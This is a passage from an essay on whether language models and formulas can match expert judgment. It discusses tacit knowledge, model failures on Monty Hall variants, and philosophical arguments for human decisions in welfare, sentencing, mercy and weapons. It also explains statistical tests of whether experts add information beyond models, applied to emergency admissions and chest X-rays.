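Another test suggests that the conversations did contain something about teaching mathematics. The researchers had GPT-4o write the replies itself, using either the guidance it had drawn from the conversations or general teaching tips from university websites. Replies based on the general tips did about as well overall, and one set of tips did better on caring. But replies based on the guidance from the conversations scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness.

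The researchers repeated this part of the work with two models from late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guidance from the conversations still beat the experts' framework, but it was no longer significantly better than guidance the models wrote without conversations. Perhaps the models' general training had already included enough about tutoring. An older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, produced guidance that did worse than the experts' framework.

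One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the results, though Cho and colleagues found similar patterns when another company's model did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of 40 replies, and their ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The task was also in text, so neither the experts nor the model could see the pupil's face or hear their voice, and the study doesn't show what an experienced teacher learns from them.

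### How physicists decide what to ignore

Collins and Thorne discuss a case where much of the expertise may never be written down. In an earlier study, Collins had sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them said it was professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations. They still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it further. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the paper and journal kept citing the same small circle, and that attacks on relativity were long out of date.

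Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other, in small groups that language models have no access to. There is almost no written discussion of a new idea when it first appears, so a model trained on text has little to learn from. Ignoring everything that few people cite would not help, because that would exclude every original idea. Physicists also know when to make an exception, as they did when they paid attention to Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne note that physicists are more likely to listen to a wild idea from someone who has earned their respect.

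This is a plausible account of how physicists learn, but it is weaker evidence about what a model could do. Some of the reasons they gave concern public facts that software can look up, such as an author's record and a journal's citations, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They base their case on how models get their information, not on a trial in which a model read the fringe paper. The episode also doesn't establish that the physicists were right, since any merit in a paper that everyone ignores is unlikely to be discovered.

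### Would the survivors want a car?

Collins and Thorne tested language models on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game-show host. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. After a contestant chooses a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think the improvement came from people discussing the glass doors online, or from developers correcting the answer by hand.

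In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. All 20 models recommended switching to box B. The ten people whose answers they used all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. In that case the contestant should stay with box A, which contains a goat two times in three.

The contrast is striking, but the group of people was small, and Collins and Thorne set aside four of its 14 answers. One of these was simply "yes", which agreed with the models. The test was also probably not about tacit knowledge, because anyone can put into words that a goat is more useful than a car when there is no petrol. The models didn't apply this fact to the question, a failure closer to Dreyfus's problem of recognising what is relevant. Collins and Thorne suggest something similar when they say that the amount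 of writing about a standard puzzle can outweigh a small change in the question.

Collins and Thorne expect newer models to pass once people have discussed the puzzle in print. A newer model's success on it would therefore prove little, and a fair repeat would need a new twist and more people. One of their observations fits poorly with their explanation. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Few people can have written about that version, and he and Thorne admit they don't know how ChatGPT succeeded.

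Recent work in mathematics is stronger evidence against Collins and Thorne's general claim that language models fail when a new kind of question goes beyond what people have written about. Chuma and colleagues describe AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models edit draft proofs and software checks every edit. It proved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, so it can't simply have repeated known solutions. Collins and Thorne could reply that they already allow for machines in sciences where everyone agrees on the rules, and that a proof checker applies very strict ones, while no such checker can determine which paper a physicist should spend a week reading.

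### Traces in data

Whether a model can learn a skill from examples depends less on whether an expert can put the skill into words than on whether the skill shows up in its training data. The program AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from experts' games, and it judges positions by criteria that nobody can state. The right place for the laser's capacitor was easy to state, but circuit diagrams don't show it, so a model trained only on the diagrams could not have learned it.

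A model can learn an expert's tacit knowledge from a record of her work only if the record includes what she perceived as well as what she did. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen may write "soft, not tender" in the notes, which records her conclusion but not what her fingers felt. A model can learn from many such notes what doctors usually do next, but it can't replace the examination unless a sensor supplies the missing input. Goldberg's psychologists and Cho's expert teachers were unusual because all the information they had was in the file.

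Some expertise leads people to do nothing. A physicist who recognises a fringe paper and ignores it leaves the same record as one who never came across it, since neither cites it. An official who hears an odd answer and rightly lets it pass may not record it either.

Someone also has to decide whose decisions a model should learn from. The support company could identify its top performers by counting solved problems. If a welfare office labelled its fastest officials as top performers, the model would learn what makes officials fast, even if everyone in the office knew that somebody slower was better at the job.

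Collective knowledge changes before the data reflect it. If customers come to like rougher loaves, the baker hears about it in the shop, while a model trained on last year's loaves keeps rejecting them. Faster data collection would shorten this delay. Collins and Thorne accept that software can increasingly handle speech and might one day learn from experts' conversations, but they think it would need structured exposure similar to an apprenticeship. They also worry about who would control the software's input. Recording could also change the conversations, because a physicist may be less frank about a colleague's work with a microphone in the room.

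In Go and in formal proof, a machine can learn without records of what experts did, because it can test its own attempts. A welfare office has no comparable test for whether it treated a claimant correctly, so a model there depends much more on what people have recorded.

This makes the radiologist's tacit knowledge easier for a model to learn than that of the official on a home visit, even if neither can explain what they know. A screening programme can store the image, the radiologist's rating and often the eventual diagnosis for very large numbers of women. The official's file may contain only the completed form and her decision, without the pause or tone of voice that made her ask another question.

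## Fairness in the single case, mercy and the voice of the person affected

Suppose a benefits agency recorded even applicants' pauses and tone of voice, and its model then predicted as well as its best official. Some people would still want a person to decide. They may think human experience matters as information, because someone who has been poor knows things about poverty that lead to better decisions. A machine might in principle receive that knowledge in another form. Or they may think human experience matters as standing, meaning authority to decide that comes from the decider's position in relation to the affected person.

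We can test whether human experience matters only as information, or also for standing, by considering a machine that has all the information a person could have and reaches the same decision. If the affected person has no complaint left, experience mattered only as information. Any complaint that remains is about standing, and more data will not resolve it.

### Correcting a rule that fits badly

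In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains why a good law can give a bad result. Laws have to be written in general terms, and practical affairs are too varied for any general statement to be right every time. When the wording handles a case badly, the judge should decide as the legislator would have if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity, and considers it a better kind of justice than strict application of the law. He compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

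Equity would help the claimant who lost her payment because she spent five weeks abroad with her dying mother when the limit was four. If a language model restored the payment for a reason the legislators would have accepted, it is hard to see what she would still lack. So in this case, experience matters for the information it provides.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has made the fullest case against a right to a human decision, and part of it applies to equity. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that legislators often choose a rule with a fixed list of relevant facts, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, over a standard such as "drive reasonably", and that this choice excludes later arguments from unexpected facts. On this view, neither an official nor a machine applying the four-week rule should consider the deathbed.

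Whether that is right depends on what the legislators intended. They may have accepted some harsh results in return for a limit that everyone can understand and no official can bend, or they may not have thought of deathbeds. Deciding between these readings takes a judgement about the purpose of the law. Huq counted welfare claims among the decisions that suit machines, although he thought machines would not be able to make ethical or other normative decisions in the foreseeable future. The welfare claim involving the five-week absence requires such a decision.

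### Reasons that change from case to case

Aristotle's correction still ends in a better rule, since the judge supplies what the legislator would have written. Some modern philosophers, called particularists, doubt that moral judgement depends on rules at all. Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If you lent me a book, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from a library. John McDowell made the related claim in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a kind person sees what a situation requires, and that no set of principles written in advance would capture everything she sees.

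The same thing can happen in a benefit claim. A household usually needs less help if an adult son pays the rent, but if he left school to earn the money, the same payment may be a sign that the household needs more. A defender of principles could write a longer principle that mentions school, but Dancy would expect another case to be an exception to that one too.

Particularism is a good objection to a score that adds up facts with fixed weights, because a fixed weight moves the score in the same direction in every case. It is a weaker objection to models that learn how facts combine, since these can let the son's payment raise the score for one family and lower it for another. A particularist should still doubt that success on past cases guarantees success on a new one, but the same doubt applies to an experienced official.

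When people ask for a decision on the merits of their own case, they sometimes mean that the behaviour of similar people should not count as evidence about them. Huq explains the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue now, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. If the screen was not blue, the owner can dismiss the mistake, but the friend should perhaps have her eyes checked. Her evidence, unlike the owner's, depended on what was actually on the screen.

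Huq accepts that this matters when the state blames someone for a past act. If people are penalized because of what others like them tend to do, behaving well does not help anyone avoid a penalty. But he denies that it matters for predictions, and he points out that a machine can use evidence about the individual and that a human can rely on averages. The owner and the friend differ only in the information they have, and a camera pointed at the screen would have served as well as the friend.

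### Who benefits from discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy in practice. They have more cases than they can handle and rules that often conflict, so they have to choose which rules to enforce and which people to spend time on. This discretion lets them respond to each person's circumstances. Lipsky found that they also use it to manage their workload, by stereotyping people or favouring clients who are likely to succeed.

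James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), adds a reason to value people close to the case. He uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge that people acquire by working in one place, and he argues that large official schemes depend on it even when their planners ignore it. When workers protest by following every regulation exactly, work slows drastically, which suggests that they normally depart from the regulations to get the work done. Most of this knowledge is information about what works locally, though much of it is never written down.

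Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence against discretion in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in judgement. In one study, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases. They agreed unanimously to impose a prison term in only three. In a fraud case where the average term was 8.5 years, the longest was life. A particularist can't explain this variation as sensitivity to the case, because all the judges had the same case and so the same reasons. The study left out seeing the defendant, as judges do in court, but there is no obvious reason why that would make them more consistent.

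Huq reports a similar pattern in actual sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding, and differences between judges then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq acknowledges that disparities alone don't prove that an arrangement is flawed, since judging a disparity requires a view of why we punish. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to arguments of this kind by saying that such comparisons leave out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. That may be a reason to keep discretion, but it doesn't justify giving two people different sentences for the same conduct.

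Discretion also favours some people in predictable ways. A claimant who writes well, or who has a relative who knows the office manager, has a better chance of getting an exception. Huq expects wealth, social class and knowledge of the system to largely predict who appeals to a human. Levesque (2024) uses the phrase "analog privilege" for cases where an elite gets human attention while most people get automated treatment. Levesque's examples include online platforms that moderate posts in bulk but give a select few users human review.

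An agency can reduce this unfairness by recording each exception and applying it to everyone in the same position. This fits equity, because an equitable decision is one that the legislator would have put into the law. Another claimant at a parent's deathbed should then get the same result without needing a personal connection.

### Mercy

Writing exceptions into the rules works less well for mercy. In a February 2026 lecture, the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved and which legal rules can't fully explain (UConn School of Law, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The woman at her mother's deathbed deserves her benefit. But a claimant who really did move abroad, hid it, and came back ill and penniless would owe the money, and could only ask the agency to let her off.

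Critics consider mercy unfair to those who don't receive it. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) discusses sceptics such as Dan Markel, who argues that mercy gives an offender less punishment than she deserves and treats other offenders unequally. Tuckness and Parrish (2014) argue that mercy had a secure place in Western public life for centuries, until Enlightenment ideals of impartiality and equality brought it into conflict with justice.

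Huq objects that mercy is a poor foundation for a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. This defeats the claim that each person may demand a merciful human. It is a weaker objection to keeping someone in the system who can show mercy. Governors, for example, can pardon prisoners even though no prisoner is entitled to a pardon.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, claim that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. The summary of the 2026 lecture claims only that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. A model trained on past pardons could predict whom a governor would pardon, but if mercy is undeserved, no fact about the prisoner makes a pardon the correct output.

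Mercy also seems to require standing, meaning that whoever shows it must be entitled to exact what they give up. A bank's software can write off a debt, but it is the bank that forgives it. When computers apply an amnesty granted by a legislature, the legislature is the one showing mercy. An official who waives a debt to the state gives up something that isn't hers, but she can do so because the public has delegated that power to her. If a legislature delegated the same power to software, it is unclear whether the results would be mercy or merely arbitrary.

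Ethical considerations may disappear long before anyone asks whether a machine can be merciful. *A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025) studied the design of an AI system for healthcare processes and found that early choices about what the system would represent excluded important ethical considerations. Designers could have chosen differently, so this loss, at least, is a loss of information.

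### Judges who could become defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson have an argument for human judges that would survive any improvement in accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, hold that the person who judges should be able to end up in the position of the person judged. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to the same judgement themselves, so that judging is a form of self-rule.
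- Premise 2: A machine can neither stand trial nor suffer punishment.
- Conclusion: A machine should not judge people, even if its verdicts are better.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members can think "there but for the grace of God go I" about the defendant. They add that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

A juror's sense of what prison would do to a person is information that a model could also learn, from thousands of prisoners' accounts. The model might then know more than a juror who has never been inside a prison. Premise 2 would still be true, so the argument depends on standing.

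*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal serves further purposes, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Human judges who were exempt from the law might be harsh because they would never face the penalties themselves, or might bend the law to suit themselves. A machine with no interests of its own has no such motive, and the citizens who choose to use it remain subject to its rulings. This is a good answer to the worry that judges would escape the rules they impose. It won't satisfy someone who believes that only a fellow citizen may punish, but that belief is very close to premise 1 and needs its own defence.

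The argument also applies poorly to many human decision-makers. A salaried official is unlikely ever to claim the benefit she administers. If a real chance of changing places is necessary, she may lack the standing to decide, and so may a wealthy judge. If a bare possibility is enough, it may do little to make her careful. Role reversal is most convincing for juries, because jurors are ordinary people who are drawn at random and return to their usual lives afterwards.

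Henderson and Brennan-Marquez value role reversal partly because it makes mercy easier. But people find it easier to imagine changing places with some defendants than with others. A judge may see his own son in a student caught with drugs but only a dealer in a boy from a poorer district, so he may show mercy to the defendants who have most in common with him.

### Killing and the understanding of death

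In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote a report on lethal autonomous robots for the UN Human Rights Council. Much of it concerns whether such weapons could obey the laws of war. One part sets that question aside and asks whether it would be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. Heyns's reasoning can be put in this form:

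- Premise 1: Whoever decides to kill should be able to grasp what a death costs and should take that cost on themselves.
- Premise 2: Machines lack "morality and mortality", so they can do neither.
- Conclusion: Machines should not have the power of life and death over people, however well they perform.

Heyns compares this with legal systems' reluctance to try people in their absence. He applies the argument even to enemy fighters, whom a soldier may lawfully kill, so it does not depend on concerns about civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch also treats dignity as a separate objection, alongside practical ones such as the difficulty an autonomous weapon would have in telling peaceful protesters from violent ones. Better sensors and training might reduce that difficulty, but the dignity objection would remain because the machine would still not be mortal.

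The most serious reply is that people would die because of a ban. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign would wrongly kill ten civilians and machines would wrongly kill six. Someone who insists on soldiers would have to explain to the families of the four additional victims why it mattered so much who decided. Heyns calls the moral objection "overriding", meaning that no level of technical performance could outweigh it. That is easier to accept if the machines would save few lives than if they would save many, and the premises alone give no reason to treat the number as irrelevant.

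Modern armies also kill many people without anyone considering each death. An artillery crew that fires at coordinates may never learn who was there. Heyns asks for deliberation only where it is feasible, which makes the demand more realistic but excludes much of ordinary warfare. Being mortal also doesn't make a person reflect. An operator who approves each target in a few seconds understands death but decides without using that understanding.

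Heyns also worries that machines built to meet the minimum legal standard would never show more restraint than it requires, as soldiers sometimes do. George Orwell recalled such a moment from the Spanish Civil War, when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench half dressed and holding up his trousers. A targeting system would have been correct to classify the man as an enemy combatant, but Orwell didn't fire, partly because the man now looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

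An army could hold its machines to a stricter standard than the law requires, including a rule about men who are plainly not fighting. It would have to foresee cases like the man holding up his trousers, or train a system to recognise similar scenes. This part of the argument for human control is therefore at least partly about information, and soldiers' capacity for revenge weighs against it. The demand that someone bear the burden of the death is about moral standing instead.

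Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he thinks there might be an obligation to keep a person in the loop for drone strikes if doing so meant fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. His concern is that automation makes it easier to use force. This argument would not apply if the person made no difference to the number of strikes.

### A hearing that can change the result

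Huq also examines an argument from the person's interest in answering back. One version goes like this:

- Premise 1: When an authority takes something important from a person, it owes that person a hearing by someone whose mind they can change.
- Premise 2: An automated system that has settled on an output has no mind to change.
- Conclusion: A human being with the power to alter the decision must hear the person.

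The usual illustration is a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor solved her problem by telling someone what she knew, which was information the system didn't have.

Huq responds to her argument as one about information. He argues that people with bad claims will appeal as well as people with good ones, and that a reviewer can't reliably tell them apart. When the reviewer reverses a correct refusal, a benefit may go to someone who doesn't qualify instead of someone in need. If a kind of fact keeps turning up in appeals, Huq would add it to the model, so that people who never appeal benefit too. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that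 meets industry standards and doesn't rely on flawed data.

This is persuasive for errors that many people share. It is less persuasive for facts too rare to learn from, and someone has to hear several cases like Catherine Taylor's before anyone can notice a pattern. An agency could still collect corrections through software and have people audit the system, which is closer to what Huq recommends than a hearing for each person would be.

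Some defenders of hearings think they matter even when they don't change the result. Huq cites Jerry Mashaw's suggestion that we need to explain and justify our actions, and that losing the chance to do so denies our self-worth. But he doubts that a human hearing protects dignity. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may go through a claimant's failings aloud in public and take a dislike to her. Huq also mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

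Preferences for human or AI decisions may also change. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research in which people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, while The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI. Such a preference is a reason to offer people a choice, at least where doing so places little burden on others, but it isn't enough to show that a machine decision wrongs them.

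Premise 2 has become harder to defend since Huq wrote. A language model can change its recommendation after reading a claimant's answer, which an official who decided before the hearing will not do. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada. The claimant has a hearing, an AI system recommends a ruling from the transcript and other documents, and a human referee reviews and signs it. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagrees and revises the ruling, the state agency investigates the discrepancy. It is uncertain whether anything the claimant said could change the referee's mind in five minutes.

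If the point of a hearing is that good reasons should affect the result, a responsive machine may do better than such a referee. But the machine can't offer the claimant a person who exercises power over her and has to answer to her for it. She may want that person to admit a mistake, or to tell her to her face why her reasons were not enough. This interest concerns her standing, and Huq's points about error rates don't refute it. It is less clear that this interest justifies a hearing in every case, because hearings take resources from other claimants, and Huq notes that the state already makes many decisions without giving reasons.

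### When the listener doesn't believe the speaker

A hearing does little for a person whom nobody believes. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give her less credibility than she deserves. One of Fricker's examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. Robinson has a public hearing before jurors who have the power to acquit him and could in theory stand trial themselves. This doesn't help him, because they cannot imagine themselves in his place or take his word against a white woman's.

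In Fricker's account, the jury lost a true report of what happened, which a less prejudiced listener, or perhaps a machine, might have used. The jury also wronged Robinson as someone capable of knowing and telling the truth. That wrong would remain even if the jurors had acquitted him on other evidence while still assuming that he was lying.

Software that doesn't process a person's accent or face avoids some occasions for this prejudice. But officials may write "claims to be in pain" about people they distrust and "is in pain" about others, and a model trained on their notes can learn to discount the same people. A system that takes no testimony avoids this unequal treatment only by disregarding everyone's word, which most harms people whose circumstances appear in no other record.

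## Testing whether experts know something the model does not

A person who listens to a claimant may learn something that gives them good reason to override the score. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and temperament to predict that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

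The broken leg is an easy case because nobody disputes the fracture, and it almost certainly keeps the professor at home. Officials more often learn things whose meaning is uncertain. For example, a claimant who answers too quickly may be hiding something, or she may be in a hurry.

The best-known real case involves Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm; sunlight on clouds had apparently set it off. He doubted the report because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. He could state all of these reasons, and engineers could have built some of them into the software.

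We can't infer from Petrov's success how often such judgements are right. The United States never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have had a perfect record. In hospitals, people remember the nurse who ignored a reassuring score and saved a patient, and forget the hunches that were wrong. To estimate a rate, we need every case in which the expert and the model disagreed, including the uneventful ones.

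### Experts against formulas

Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians and simple formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the clinicians did better in hardly any. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%.

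Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to models when the available information included a clinical interview. An interview may occasionally reveal a decisive fact that the model lacks, such as a broken leg, but it also supplies many vivid details that predict nothing. Experts' inconsistency probably explains part of the result too, as it does when a model of a judge's own decisions predicts better than the judge.

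Studies that compare experts with formulas are a good guide to which should decide if only one can, but they don't show whether the expert knew anything that would have improved the formula's prediction.

### Why a less accurate expert can still help

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain the difference with a simple equation:

Y = X + U + ε.

Y is the outcome, X is the effect of the recorded facts, U is the effect of something unrecorded, and ε is chance. The expert can see both X and U, but the model has only X.

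Suppose Y is how many days longer or shorter than average a patient will stay in hospital. The recorded facts, X, add or subtract three days. Help at home, U, subtracts one day if the patient has it and adds one if not. Chance has a variance of 1, and each combination of X and U is equally common. If a model uses X as its prediction of Y, its error consists only of U and chance, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

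A doctor sees both facts but gives the record too little weight, adding or subtracting one day for it when she should add or subtract three. She adds or subtracts one day for help at home. Her estimates also vary from day to day with a variance of 1. The two-day error on the record adds 4 to her squared error, so her total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, three times the model's.

The hospital can still use her estimate to improve the model's prediction. The hospital has the patient's record, so it can remove the day she added or subtracted based on that record. This leaves the effect of help at home plus her inconsistency. Adding half of this remainder to the model's prediction reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5.

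| | Error alone | Error when combined with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who uses help at home | 6 | 1.5 |
| Doctor who ignores help at home | 7 | 2 |
| Doctor who copies the model | 2 | 2 |

Of the three doctors, the one who copies the model is the most accurate but adds no information to the model's prediction. The other two look about equally inaccurate, but only one is worth consulting, because that doctor has information that the model lacks.

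The same reasoning applies to choosing a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a model can become more accurate by getting better at things the expert already knew, which gives her little help. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people improved their decisions more when they worked with a model that had more of the information they lacked.

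### Swapping decisions between identical patients

In real data nobody can see U, so Alur and colleagues test for it indirectly. They start from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing to the record:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Ŷ is the expert's judgement and ⊥ means "is independent of". If this is true, then among people with the same record, knowing the expert's judgement doesn't help to predict the outcome. If it is false, the expert has something to add to any model that uses only X, however sophisticated, because every such model must give identical records the same score.

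Their test, called ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions, and then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

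Suppose two men have the same record, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. The man she admitted needs an urgent procedure, and the other recovers. Swapping her decisions would create two errors. If instead only the man she sent home had needed the procedure, swapping would remove two errors. When the doctor treats both men alike, or both have the same outcome, swapping doesn't change the number of errors.

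If an expert knows nothing beyond the record, swapping her decisions between paired patients should improve them as often as it makes them worse. If the swaps nearly always make her decisions worse, she must have been able to tell the patients apart. The test is less reliable when the paired records differ, because she may simply have noticed the recorded difference.

### Patients with internal bleeding

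Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. An emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days after being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

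They compared the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. International guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
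| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The cut-off of 7 gives the highest accuracy, but using it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had bad outcomes, whereas the doctors sent home 1%. Accuracy weights a needless night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage equally. If a missed haemorrhage is more than about three times as bad, the doctors' decisions are better than this rule. The guideline cut-off is closer to the doctors' priorities, and the results at that cut-off were similar.

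The researchers then formed 500 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions increased errors in 21 pairs and reduced them in 2. If the doctors had been unable to tell these patients apart, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about once in 30,000 tries. Among all 1,808 possible pairs, some of which did not match exactly, swapping increased errors in 66 and reduced them in 4.

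This is convincing evidence that the doctors used something beyond the nine inputs, but nine is very few. They don't include the patient's age, or whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. If older patients do worse, a doctor could pass the test just by considering age, which every hospital records. The score also sorts haemoglobin levels into bands, so two patients the test treats as identical may have had different readings that the doctor could see. Alur and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the inputs, but their conclusion still applies only to the information behind this score.

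Admission can also affect which outcomes the hospital records, which is a form of the selective labels problem. An admitted patient may receive an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome, even though the same patient might have recovered at home. This would make the doctors seem better at predicting bad outcomes than they were. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because the researchers could see when discharged patients came back.

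The test also doesn't measure how much the doctors' knowledge is worth. Only 23 of the 500 pairs provided any information, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

### Groups that no model can tell apart

Exact matches quickly become scarce as inputs are added. Even with nine inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with identical records within each group, most of them with only a few people. No two chest X-rays are identical. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore looked for cases that models can't distinguish even though the records differ.

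They call this algorithmic indistinguishability, and they define it for a chosen set F of models that someone might realistically use. A group S is indistinguishable if, within it, no model's score rises or falls much with the outcome:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every f in F,

where Cov is the covariance and α is a small number. The next step is to check whether the expert's judgement does vary with the outcome inside the group.

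If it does, the hospital can fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement within that group. If the covariance between the two is c, the line reduces the squared error by c² divided by the variance of the expert's judgement. On a scale from 0 to 1 this variance can't exceed ¼, so the reduction is at least 4c². Alur and colleagues prove that the line's squared error is lower than that of every model in F by at least 4c² − 2α. If c is 0.1 and α is negligible, the difference is at least 0.04.

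The researchers tested the method on eight models from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The task was to determine whether each of 500 images showed atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the models with three other radiologists. Overall, the models and the three radiologists did about equally well.

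All eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the images, or 29.6%. Within this group, the models' answers couldn't separate patients with a collapsed lung from those without one, but the radiologists' answers could to some extent. One radiologist cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapsed lung but missed 16% of those who had one. Another cleared 47.6% and missed 27.4%, and the third cleared 19.0% and missed 6.6%.

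The practical gain is smaller than it appears from these figures, which imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The models classified every patient as having it, so they were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. The radiologists' answers contained information that the models' lacked, but a hospital that replaced the models' answers with the radiologists' would have made about as many errors, with fewer false alarms and more missed diagnoses.

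The three radiologists saw only the X-rays, so whatever they added came from skill and not from unrecorded information. A newer model might learn that skill. The answers counted as correct came from other radiologists, so the three may have done well partly because they shared their colleagues' habits.

Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern when participants looked at photographs of teams that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The researchers' model was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. But the participants' guesses helped predict success among teams that the model scored alike. The model used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, so the participants may have noticed something that these features left out. A model that used the photograph itself might also have detected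 it.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used the method to estimate how much the emergency doctors' knowledge could improve predictions. They sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups within which short decision trees could improve the prediction only slightly. The doctors' decisions were still informative within these groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 among the 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

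Asking doctors about only some patients looked more promising. One rule left decisions about a single group of patients to doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who had bad outcomes and needlessly admitted 53.6% of the others, compared with 77.0% under the doctors' own decisions. Guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients with bad outcomes, so the rule falls short. It was also picked as one of the best of 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients, so it will probably do worse on new patients.

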